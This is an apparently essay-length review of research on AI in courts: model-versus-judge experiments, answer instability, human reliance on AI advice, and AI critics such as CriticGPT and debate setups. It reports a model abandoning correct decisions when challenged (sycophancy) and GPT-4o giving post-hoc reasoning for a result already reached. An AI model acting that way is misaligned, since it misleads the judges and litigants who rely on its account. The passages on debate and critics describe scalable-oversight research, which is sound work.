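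GPT-5 read the full file in one pass, with all the cited cases and statutes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, o4-mini at 79%, Llama 4 Maverick at 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 at 50%.

### Mistakes, discretion and mercy

Posner and Saran took the word "error" from Klerman and Spamann, and they doubt that it always fits. Wyoming has a rule, but South Dakota has a standard, a test in which the judge weighs several factors. Klerman and Spamann treat that standard as if it always favoured the shared home state. Posner and Saran think the materials allow a judge to depart from it for various reasons, including a view about which state has the better law. One judge made at least an arguable use of the standard in finding the shared home "trivial" beside the links to Kansas, where the accident, car rental and medical treatment had all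 taken place.

The experiment also has a confound, which Klerman and Spamann recognised. Wyoming's law is a rule that favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's is a standard that favours the shared home. A judge who prefers the law of the place of the accident will seem to follow the law more closely in Wyoming, whatever she thinks of rules and standards. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

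These caveats shrink the gap between GPT-5 and the judges, but they don't remove it. Posner and Saran read the reasons given by the 26 South Dakota judges who missed the expected answer. Fourteen had written that the parties lived in different states, because Rodgers had moved after the accident. Discretion doesn't excuse that mistake, and a model could point out such mistakes in a judge's draft without deciding anything.

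The rest of the disagreement is about the role of judges. Formalism is the view that judges do or should decide by legal rules alone. Realism is the view that other considerations, such as justice, policy and sympathy, also shape their decisions, and many realists think this is often good. To a formalist, these experiments show the model making fewer errors than the judges. If specific direction is not part of the crime, a remorseful officer is as guilty as a defiant one, and the judge can usually take remorse into account at sentencing. To a realist, letting the model decide cases would remove the discretion that judges use to soften harsh rules, show mercy and gradually change the law.

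The damages cap is the realist's best example. The judges applied it 31% of the time, although applying it was the expected answer in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some were reluctant to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, but admit that the sample is too small to establish this. Still, fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment. If every court had applied the caps as written, as GPT-5 did, it is hard to see what would have created pressure to reconsider them.

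The Kansas court, however, ended the cap in a constitutional ruling that anyone could read and criticise. In the experiment, 17 South Dakota judges chose Nebraska law when Kansas law was the expected answer, and none of them mentioned the cap. If they were avoiding it, the losing side could not challenge that reason on appeal. Realism is a good defence of judges who explain why they are departing from a rule, but a much weaker one when they give other reasons.

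When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take a realist approach to the war crimes case, it discussed policy and the realities of warfare, but only to justify the result it had already reached without considering them. They think GPT-4o may have learned the official account of judging, in which judges apply the law and do not make it, from its training text. If so, telling a model to use discretion may change its written reasoning more than its decision. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and they did not repeat these prompts on the newer ones.

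*Judge AI* also argues that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided like a student, and nobody thinks students judge better than professionals. This argument is weaker than it seems, because years on the bench may teach a judge to run a trial and assess witnesses without making her any better at applying a precedent on paper in under an hour. It is easier to accept Posner and Saran's more modest suggestion that AI could resolve low-stakes disputes that depend on the mechanical application of rules, subject to review by human judges.

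### Asking the same question again

Language models are less consistent on harder questions than GPT-5's perfect score might suggest. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented and summarised each in five paragraphs, with the facts and the best arguments for both sides. They put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The early reasoning model o1, tested on only 50 of the questions, gave both answers on 14 of them.

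A question counts as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5's unstable questions had only one or two such answers. Two litigants with identical cases would therefore get different results less often than those percentages suggest. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same considerations differently. When Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment with settings that should have reproduced the same outputs, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions changed.

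Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each rephrased 2,000 times, and found that small changes in wording could change the answers. Five questions is a small sample, but this sensitivity is a serious problem for judges who ask a chatbot what a word in a statute ordinarily means. A judge can also try several phrasings and stop at the answer she likes. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that asking chatbots such questions makes rulings more objective. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about ordinary meaning with those of ordinary people and found at best a moderate correlation. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) calls the experimental results behind the practice brittle and arbitrary.

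Posner and Saran checked for this in the car accident case by telling GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and that the facts had been chosen deliberately. The results were identical, which is reassuring, but testing one new prompt is much weaker evidence than testing 2,000.

Newer models' decisions in hard cases can still change with the order in which the two sides appear. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model configurations decided who should win. When the researchers swapped the order of the sides, the winner changed in 11% to 18% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% with GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

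Suttle and Lillis attribute most of these flips to the order of the arguments, which is convincing for some models and doubtful for others. They compare the flips with how often a model departs from its own usual answer when it sees no arguments. But two runs of the same question can disagree up to twice as often as a single run departs from the usual answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer 3% to 5% of the time, so chance would explain flips in at most 10% of trials, but it flipped in 16% to 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer 8% to 11% of the time, so its 11% flip rate could be ordinary variation. These models have probably improved since, but on this evidence, whether the cause is argument order or chance, it would be rash to assume that a model would give the same answer to a close legal question if asked again.

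### How consistent are judges?

None of these studies asked the same judge the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with a model's instability. The car accident experiment comes closest, because several judges decided each version of the case file. Of the thirteen judges who had the version with a South Dakota court, a Kansas accident and a sympathetic plaintiff, seven chose Nebraska law and six chose Kansas law. Parker's result would have depended almost entirely on which judge she drew, and the two possible results differed by $500,000.

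The hard questions in the other studies also exist only because appeals judges disagreed about them. When a model's answers to such a question vary between runs, they differ much as the judges' votes did. But a dissenting judge publishes her reasons and the parties can count the votes, while someone who asks a model once sees a single confident answer, with no sign that the next run might contradict it.

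The "hungry judge" effect is a poor basis for policy, although advocates of AI in court often cite it as a more dramatic example of human inconsistency. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, for example, usually went last. Andreas Glöckner's simulations showed that scheduling could produce at least part of the pattern, because favourable decisions take longer and boards may avoid starting a long case just before a break. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that the effect was too large to be plausible. The car accident experiment is better evidence that judges are inconsistent, because the judges received their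 files at random.

### One model in every court

Some critics worry that a widely used model would replace scattered human errors with the same error everywhere. Suppose 1,000 similar cases depend on one rule, and any reader has a 10% chance of misreading it. If 1,000 judges each decide one case independently, about 100 cases will be decided wrongly. If one model decides them all and reads the rule the same way each time, there is a 90% chance that none are wrong and a 10% chance that all are. The average number of errors is the same, but the legal system can notice scattered errors more easily. Disagreements between courts attract appeals, and settling them is one of the US Supreme Court's main jobs. If every court makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to settle, and an appeals court that consults the same model may repeat the mistake.

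In the car accident experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 50%, close to the judges' 52%, but it followed South Dakota's standard in every run and Wyoming's rule in none. It would have applied the wrong law to every litigant in Wyoming, apparently because it favoured the shared home state whatever the law required.

Using models from several companies would only partly help. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that their three main models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers but with the actual court on only 46% to 54%. Similar training might explain this, although the summaries could also have biased all three models in the same direction. Models share a clearer weakness when the law has changed. Courts often have to apply the version of a statute that was in force when the events happened, even if the legislature has since amended it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026)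 tested nine model configurations on this, and all of them scored above 70% when the new version governed and below 25% when the old one did. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old law, and more reasoning did not reliably help. One version of GPT-5.6 scored 41% at low effort and 33% at maximum effort.

A second model may not provide an independent check on the first. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, used three models to grade legal reasoning. The models ranked the answers consistently, but their grades followed a pattern they shared with each other and not with the human graders. The quality of the reasoning was also essentially unrelated to whether a model's prediction matched the court's decision, so a judge cannot assume that a well-argued answer is right.

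The argument about uniform error has two weaknesses. First, it depends on human errors being more scattered than they are. In the South Dakota versions where Kansas law was the expected answer, 17 of 23 judges chose Nebraska, and nine of those 17 made the same mistake about where the parties lived. GPT-4o made that mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers. Second, a uniform error is easier to find and correct if somebody looks for it. A hundred test runs were enough to expose GPT-4.1's problem with Wyoming, but no test can predict which of a court system's judges will misread a file next month.

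That second point holds only if the model stays the same after the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on one set of rules in March and 98.5% in April, under the same model name. The score rose this time, but a later change could lower it. The paper promotes its developers' own rules software, which gives them a reason to stress such changes, but a court that tests a model would still need to use a fixed version or repeat the test after every update.

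### Witnesses, missing law and skilled lawyers

The experimental files were also much tidier than real cases. In the war crimes appeal both sides agreed on the facts, and in the car accident case an earlier judge had determined them, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. The experimenters supplied the cases and statutes that the parties cited, so it isn't surprising that Posner and Saran found no sign of invented citations.

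The task is harder when the authority the court relied on is missing from the options. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested language models on such cases, where the right response is to say that none of the options fits. The models did not do this reliably on their own. Combining them with a second type of model, which assigns a probability to each option, halved the number of wrong citations from the best language model in the test.

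Real filings also come from lawyers of varying skill who are trying to win. In the study by Suttle and Lillis, each AI advocate argued for a random side, so an advocate's skill should not have affected the results if only the merits counted. Yet with the large commercial models as judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in roughly 66% to 79% of their contests. Some of this effect is desirable, since judges should respond to better arguments, and human judges surely respond to better lawyers too. The study included no human judges, so it does not show whether models are any worse. It did find a weakness that matters to judges who discuss cases with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% to 18% of trials when it was given the facts and an opposing argument, but in 55% to 66% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to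 sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want.

The tidy files are less of a problem for work done mainly from documents. Appeals judges rarely hear witnesses, trial judges decide many legal questions on paper, and an AI arbitrator does the same when the parties submit only documents. The second experiment is good evidence that, on a question of law with settled facts and the relevant authorities in the file, the best models of 2025 could match or beat a judge working alone for 50 minutes. Appeals courts can also correct mistakes on such questions more easily than mistaken findings of fact. Neither experiment tested whether a model can find facts.

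## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Most proposals for AI in court leave the final decision to a person, in the hope that she will catch the system's errors and accept its correct suggestions. That requires telling good advice from bad, which is a different skill from deciding well alone. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI, but few involved judges. There seems to be no published trial in which sitting judges received language-model advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

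### Measuring reliance

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI system's answer and then answers again. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can see whether the advice repaired a mistake or caused one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the two usual measures, which Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

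- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that participants correct after seeing good advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that participants keep after seeing bad advice.

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, and a model gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72 cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 100), only the model in 18, only the judge in 8 and neither in 2. They disagree in 26 cases. Assume the judge never changes an answer the model agrees with. Her final score then depends on what she does with those 26:

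| | Cases | Right answers if she follows the model in 90% of all disagreements | Right answers if she follows 90% of good advice and resists half of the bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the model right | 18 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Only the judge right | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Neither right | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 92.2 |

A judge who defers in 90% of disagreements, whoever is right, has an RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.1. She does much better than she would alone, but slightly worse than the model. If her RSR were 0.5 and her RAIR stayed the same, she would do better than the model. She improves on the model only if the cases she correctly overrules, among the 8, outnumber those she mistakenly overrules, among the 18.

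An outsider would struggle to tell these two ways of judging apart, because the final answers match the model's in about 97 cases with the first and about 94 with the second. Researchers can learn little about over-reliance from agreement rates, like those from the Dane County trial, unless they also know which advice was right.

In law they often don't know. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams in Germany. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. The two measures also ignore cases where the judge and the model make the same mistake. There are only two such cases in the example, but there would be more if their errors overlapped, as they did when GPT-4o and several judges misread where the parties lived in the car accident case. *From Trust to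 Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of such measures, finds that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

### Judges and law students with AI help

The best evidence on working judges comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third took only the general course.

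Districts with more judges in the group trained on JudgeGPT resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure, and appeal rates fell slightly. The JudgeGPT training also increased use of the tool fourfold compared with the general course, and moved judges from asking open-ended legal questions towards improving and summarising text, where errors are easier to check. This is good evidence that AI can help an overloaded court decide more cases. It doesn't show whether judges caught JudgeGPT's errors, and appeal rates are a weak measure of that because a losing party can't appeal against a mistake nobody noticed.

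*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy directly. Courts grant default judgments when the defendant doesn't respond. Fewer than 9% of defendants respond in California debt collection cases, so usually only the court checks the creditor's paperwork. The study audited 100 of these judgments from one court. Four had defects that should have prevented any judgment, four should have been for less money, and 37 had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

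The researchers then built a GPT-4.1 assistant that checks a case file against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages behind each recommendation. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant, for up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

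Averaged over the seven requirements, the published figures give about 88% accuracy for unaided students and 93% for both aided students and the assistant alone. Worledge and colleagues emphasise that the aided students often did better than the assistant. The aided students matched or beat it on six requirements, but by two points at most, and were three points worse on the seventh. The averages do not show whether the students accepted nearly all of its recommendations or replaced about as many correct recommendations with wrong answers as the reverse. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated because the aided students gave no answers before seeing the assistant's.

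The gains also varied by type of defect. For defects that should block a judgment entirely, students with the assistant rejected 86% of the invalid cases, up from 79%, and accepted 91% of the valid ones, up from 81%. For defects that the creditor could fix by amending the complaint, they accepted more valid cases (82%, up from 70%) but rejected slightly fewer invalid ones (86%, down from 88%). The largest improvement was in spotting creditors who asked for more than their complaint had claimed, from 58% to 95%, but only 19 of the reviewed cases had that defect. When time ran out, the website marked unfinished items as satisfied, which may have caused some of the slower students' errors.

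Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 law students wrote a memo drawing together five legal sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI. Then, without AI, all of them answered questions on the law and applied it to new facts. The students who had used Gemini wrote better first memos in less time, understood the law no worse, and applied it better to the new facts. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four professors who ran the trial, said in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework.

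Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* (AI and the Future of Law), Schwarcz suggests that fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI may explain the decline. That is plausible, but the pattern could also be partly a statistical artefact. Some memos score highly because the writer had a good day or the grader was generous, and their scores will tend to fall on a second marking regardless of the revision. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

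In other experiments, too, AI usually improved law students' work. Nagl and colleagues collected 220 solutions to 15 German legal problems, mostly from students, and found that those written with AI were better than those written without it. Participants could use any model, and the researchers didn't record which, so we can't tell whether participants did better than their model would have done alone. The kind of work that benefits has also changed. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that a later model, o1-preview, made students' analysis deeper.

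### When the advice is wrong

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people catch AI errors by planting one. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment contradicted the statements in one of the three. Half of the participants saw the assessment first, and the others had to give their judgment before seeing it.

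In the case with the wrong assessment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first (66%) initially gave the right answer. After seeing the assessment, 32 (43%) were right, so the RSR in that group was at most 65% (32 of 49). Of the 76 people who saw the assessment first and had to confirm or change it, 34% were right, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 43% in the other group.

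Of the 150 people, only 25 ended up with the system's wrong answer, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt. The bad advice made these 67 doubt what the witnesses had told them but did not persuade them of the opposite. Counting only the people who adopted the system's answer would miss this doubt, which could change the verdict in a criminal trial.

A second experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used 260 people, nine cases and much clearer witness statements. Again, people who judged each case before seeing the assessment gave better initial answers. But after they saw the wrong assessments, only 31% were right in all three affected cases, about the same as the 30% among those who saw the assessments first.

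Professionals do better than these lay participants, but they still make many mistakes when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a smaller difference between experienced and inexperienced people in a teaching task. When the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time and laypeople 75.5%.

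Participants in experiments with risk scores were more cautious. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people changed their predictions about reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was right 68% of the time, whereas the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Agudo and colleagues think the stated accuracy probably explains some of this caution. If so, a judge using a fluent model that is usually right may behave more like the radiologists than like the judges who often overrode risk scores.

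Field evidence is also mixed. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners, disagree with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. This suggests over-reliance but doesn't prove it, since many of the ratings they agree with may be reasonable.

### What the pooled experiments show

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, most of which used older, non-generative systems. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

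Two details of that study matter for courts. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, and the gains in tasks where they created content. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the human and AI together did better than the stronger of the two when that was the human (g = 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54).

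In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was nearly the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Almost none of the studies overlap with the earlier set, so the finding doesn't seem to be limited to older systems.

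The second figure is less certain than the first. It rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The standard is also slightly too hard, because it uses whichever partner scored higher in each experiment, and some of those higher scores were due to luck. The results vary greatly between experiments, and few concern anything like a court case. Still, the two reviews undermine the assumption that adding a human to a good model improves the decision.

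### Attempts to improve reliance

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their results have been disappointing. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports a study in which explanations affected how often people took good advice but did not significantly change how often they resisted bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that AI helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation. Both findings can be true if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the advice, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right.

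Explanations seem to help when they let the user check the answer. A judge can do little to test a paragraph of fluent reasoning, but can verify a quotation in seconds if it links to the page. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, and people who used its explanations reported relying more. These are correlations, and sceptical people may simply look at more evidence. The California assistant quoted its sources so that users could check its answers, but every student who had the assistant also had the quotations, so that study doesn't show how much the quotations helped.

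A judge could also use a model's stated confidence to decide when to check its output, provided that confidence drops when the model is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models gave wrong legal verdicts with near-maximum confidence. In the paper's survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Encountering fabricated citations may teach people to check, though a single survey can't establish that. Users' confidence in their own ability also matters. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) links overestimating that ability to poor use of AI advice.

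Making people decide before they see the advice has had mixed results. It failed to protect the final answer in both of the Spanish guilt experiments, but Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments where it worked. In one, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial were most accurate when they made predictions both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In the other, people choosing the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal coped better with wrong advice if they had already answered. A court that adopts this rule should also keep the first answers, so that an appeals court can see how often advice changed a judge's mind, which it can't see now.

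The evidence on time pressure is mostly indirect. The Minnesota professors advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines, but everyone in their trial had the same 20 minutes to revise. Court staff who review default judgments in California may have as little as four minutes per case, less than half of what the students had. With so little time, an assistant could help more because unaided staff miss so much. It could also do more harm because staff don't open the quotations. The California researchers plan a year-long study in the court, which might settle this.

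Courts trust most in responsibility, expecting a judge who must sign an order to check it. The psychology is reasonable. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) expected people to think more systematically if reminded that the system could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. But responsibility didn't stop the Catalan officials from agreeing with RisCanvi almost every time. Public opinion may not push courts to do more, because even a cursory review can make a court appear fair. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Respondents saw decisions by a machine alone as less fair than human ones, but the difference disappeared overall when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even minimally.

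### When human review makes decisions worse

The argument against compulsory human review is that it will do more harm as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that on decision tasks with checkable answers where the AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

The 100-case example shows why. If the judge still gets 80 cases right but the model improves from 90 to 98, there are on average 19.6 cases where only the model is right and 1.6 where only the judge is. A judge who follows 90% of the good advice and resists half of the bad scored two points above the model when it got 90 right. She now gets 96.8 right, a little over one point below the model. Even if she resisted all the bad advice, she would get only 97.6, because she would lose more cases by rejecting a tenth of the good advice than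 she could gain by resisting the bad.

Those rejected answers concerned real litigants. Six of 100 randomly sampled requests for default judgment had major defects, but the California court had rejected none of the 100 on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues checked. A debtor could have her wages garnished for a debt too old to enforce. If an AI assistant flagged the date and court staff ignored the warning, human control would not protect her.

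This argument is strong for narrow questions with verifiable answers, such as whether the last payment was more than four years before the lawsuit, but much weaker for the rest of a judge's work. A court rarely knows that a model is right 98% of the time on the kind of case in front of it, and the models that applied amended statutes to old events did well or badly depending on which version governed. For sentencing or a close question of law, there may be no agreed answer to measure the judge or the model against.

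Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide, with AI as a second opinion, rather than approve or change a machine's recommendation. Another person or a committee would then examine any disagreements. In the original example, that sends 26 of the 100 cases to the extra reviewer, who must be right in more than 18 of them (69%) to beat the model. With the better model, she would get about 21 cases and have to be right in more than 92% of them. Those cases are also likely to be harder than average, so a reviewer no better than the original judge would probably not meet these thresholds.

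## Models used to criticise human reasoning

Before a hearing, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes asks an AI tool to suggest questions for a lawyer or identify weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that he does his own preparation and that the tool is "just an extra set of eyes". A language model used this way, to find faults in a person's argument, draft or decision, is an AI critic. Most experiments on AI advice test a different arrangement, in which the model proposes an answer and a person reviews it.

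Some courts are testing products that criticise human reasoning, among other functions. The start-up Learned Hand makes a tool for judges that organises case materials, drafts memos and orders and, according to LawNext (2026), flags "when lawyers bend the truth". The company says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, is piloting it for a year on certain civil motions. In Florida, chief judge Christopher Patterson told Wu that his court uses AI to analyse the law in the parties' filings and assess whether it is good law. A judge can also use AI to check the law in her own draft before she signs it.

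### Why criticism looks safer than drafting

A judge who asks a model to criticise her reasoning has already read the file and formed a view, and the reasons in her order are still her own. She gets a list of specific complaints that she can check one at a time, and if one is nonsense, she has lost only a few minutes. If she edited a model's draft instead, she would start from the model's conclusion and have to notice what was wrong with it.

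This argument is good as long as the judge can tell good complaints from bad ones. If she can't, a false complaint may push her off a correct ruling, much as wrong assessments in the Spanish guilt experiments pushed people away from correct answers they had reached alone. A model can also do harm by finding nothing important. If it reports only two misplaced commas in a draft, a tired judge is likely to treat the rest as checked.

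Criticism can also favour one side. Suppose both briefs have five weak points and the judge asks a model to criticise only the plaintiff's. Even if every criticism is correct, she will enter the hearing with five hard questions for the plaintiff's lawyer and none for the defendant's.

### Precision and recall

A critic's precision is the share of its reported faults that are real, and its recall is the share of real faults that it reports. A critic that flags every sentence has perfect recall but poor precision.

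Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of arguments that are flawed. Take 1,000 arguments, 10% of them flawed, and a critic that catches 90% of the flaws but raises a false alarm on 20% of the sound arguments:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The critic's recall is 90%, but only 90 of its 270 alarms are right, so its precision is one in three. In general,

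precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of sound arguments that set off an alarm.

Suppose an AI critic reviews 1,000 arguments, 100 of them flawed. If it catches 90 of the flaws and wrongly flags 20% of the sound arguments, only 33% of its alarms are correct (90 of 270). Catching every flaw would raise that share only to 36% (100 of 280), while reducing false alarms to 5% of sound arguments would raise it to 67% (90 of 135). If half the arguments were flawed, 82% of the original critic's alarms would be correct (450 of 550). The same tool could therefore be useful for checking careless litigants' briefs but a nuisance for a careful judge checking drafts.

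In this example, a pass from the critic is more reliable than a warning, because only 10 of the 730 arguments it passes are flawed (1.4%). This result depends on high recall. If recall were 60%, which is closer to what recent tests have found, 40 of the 760 arguments it passed would be flawed (5.3%), so a pass would only halve the original risk.

### CriticGPT and the debate experiments

OpenAI reported the best-known early test of AI critics in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The company trains its models on contractors' ratings of ChatGPT's answers, but the contractors were missing errors, so the researchers set out to help them. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to verify that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered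 code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Raters could check each critique against the inserted bugs, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

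The researchers also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. They could adjust this balance by giving longer critiques more or less credit when choosing among candidates, but they didn't know which balance was best. A court would face the same choice, and the best balance probably differs between a draft order to jail someone and a routine scheduling order.

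McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down such answers only 6% of the time. CriticGPT surely found some real errors, but the difference is hard to interpret. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and some raters may have accepted critiques that were persuasive but wrong. Most of these answers weren't code, so there was no known bug to check the critiques against.

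In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed dealing with persuasive models by having two AI systems debate opposite sides before a human judge, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine.

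Lawyers will recognise the setup, but McAleese and colleagues call it a toy setting. One important difference from a trial is that the story contained the answer, so the honest debater usually had a passage to point to.

### Missed faults

Researchers now test AI critics mainly on real scientific papers, planting errors in them and counting how many the critic reports. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and ran most of their twelve reviewing systems on both sets. The errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the paper. One system, SKEPTHICAL, was the researchers' own. It combines models from three companies, looks up cited papers and uses software to check mathematics and numbers.

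These are some of the results for astrophysics, as percentages of the planted errors found:

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
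| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

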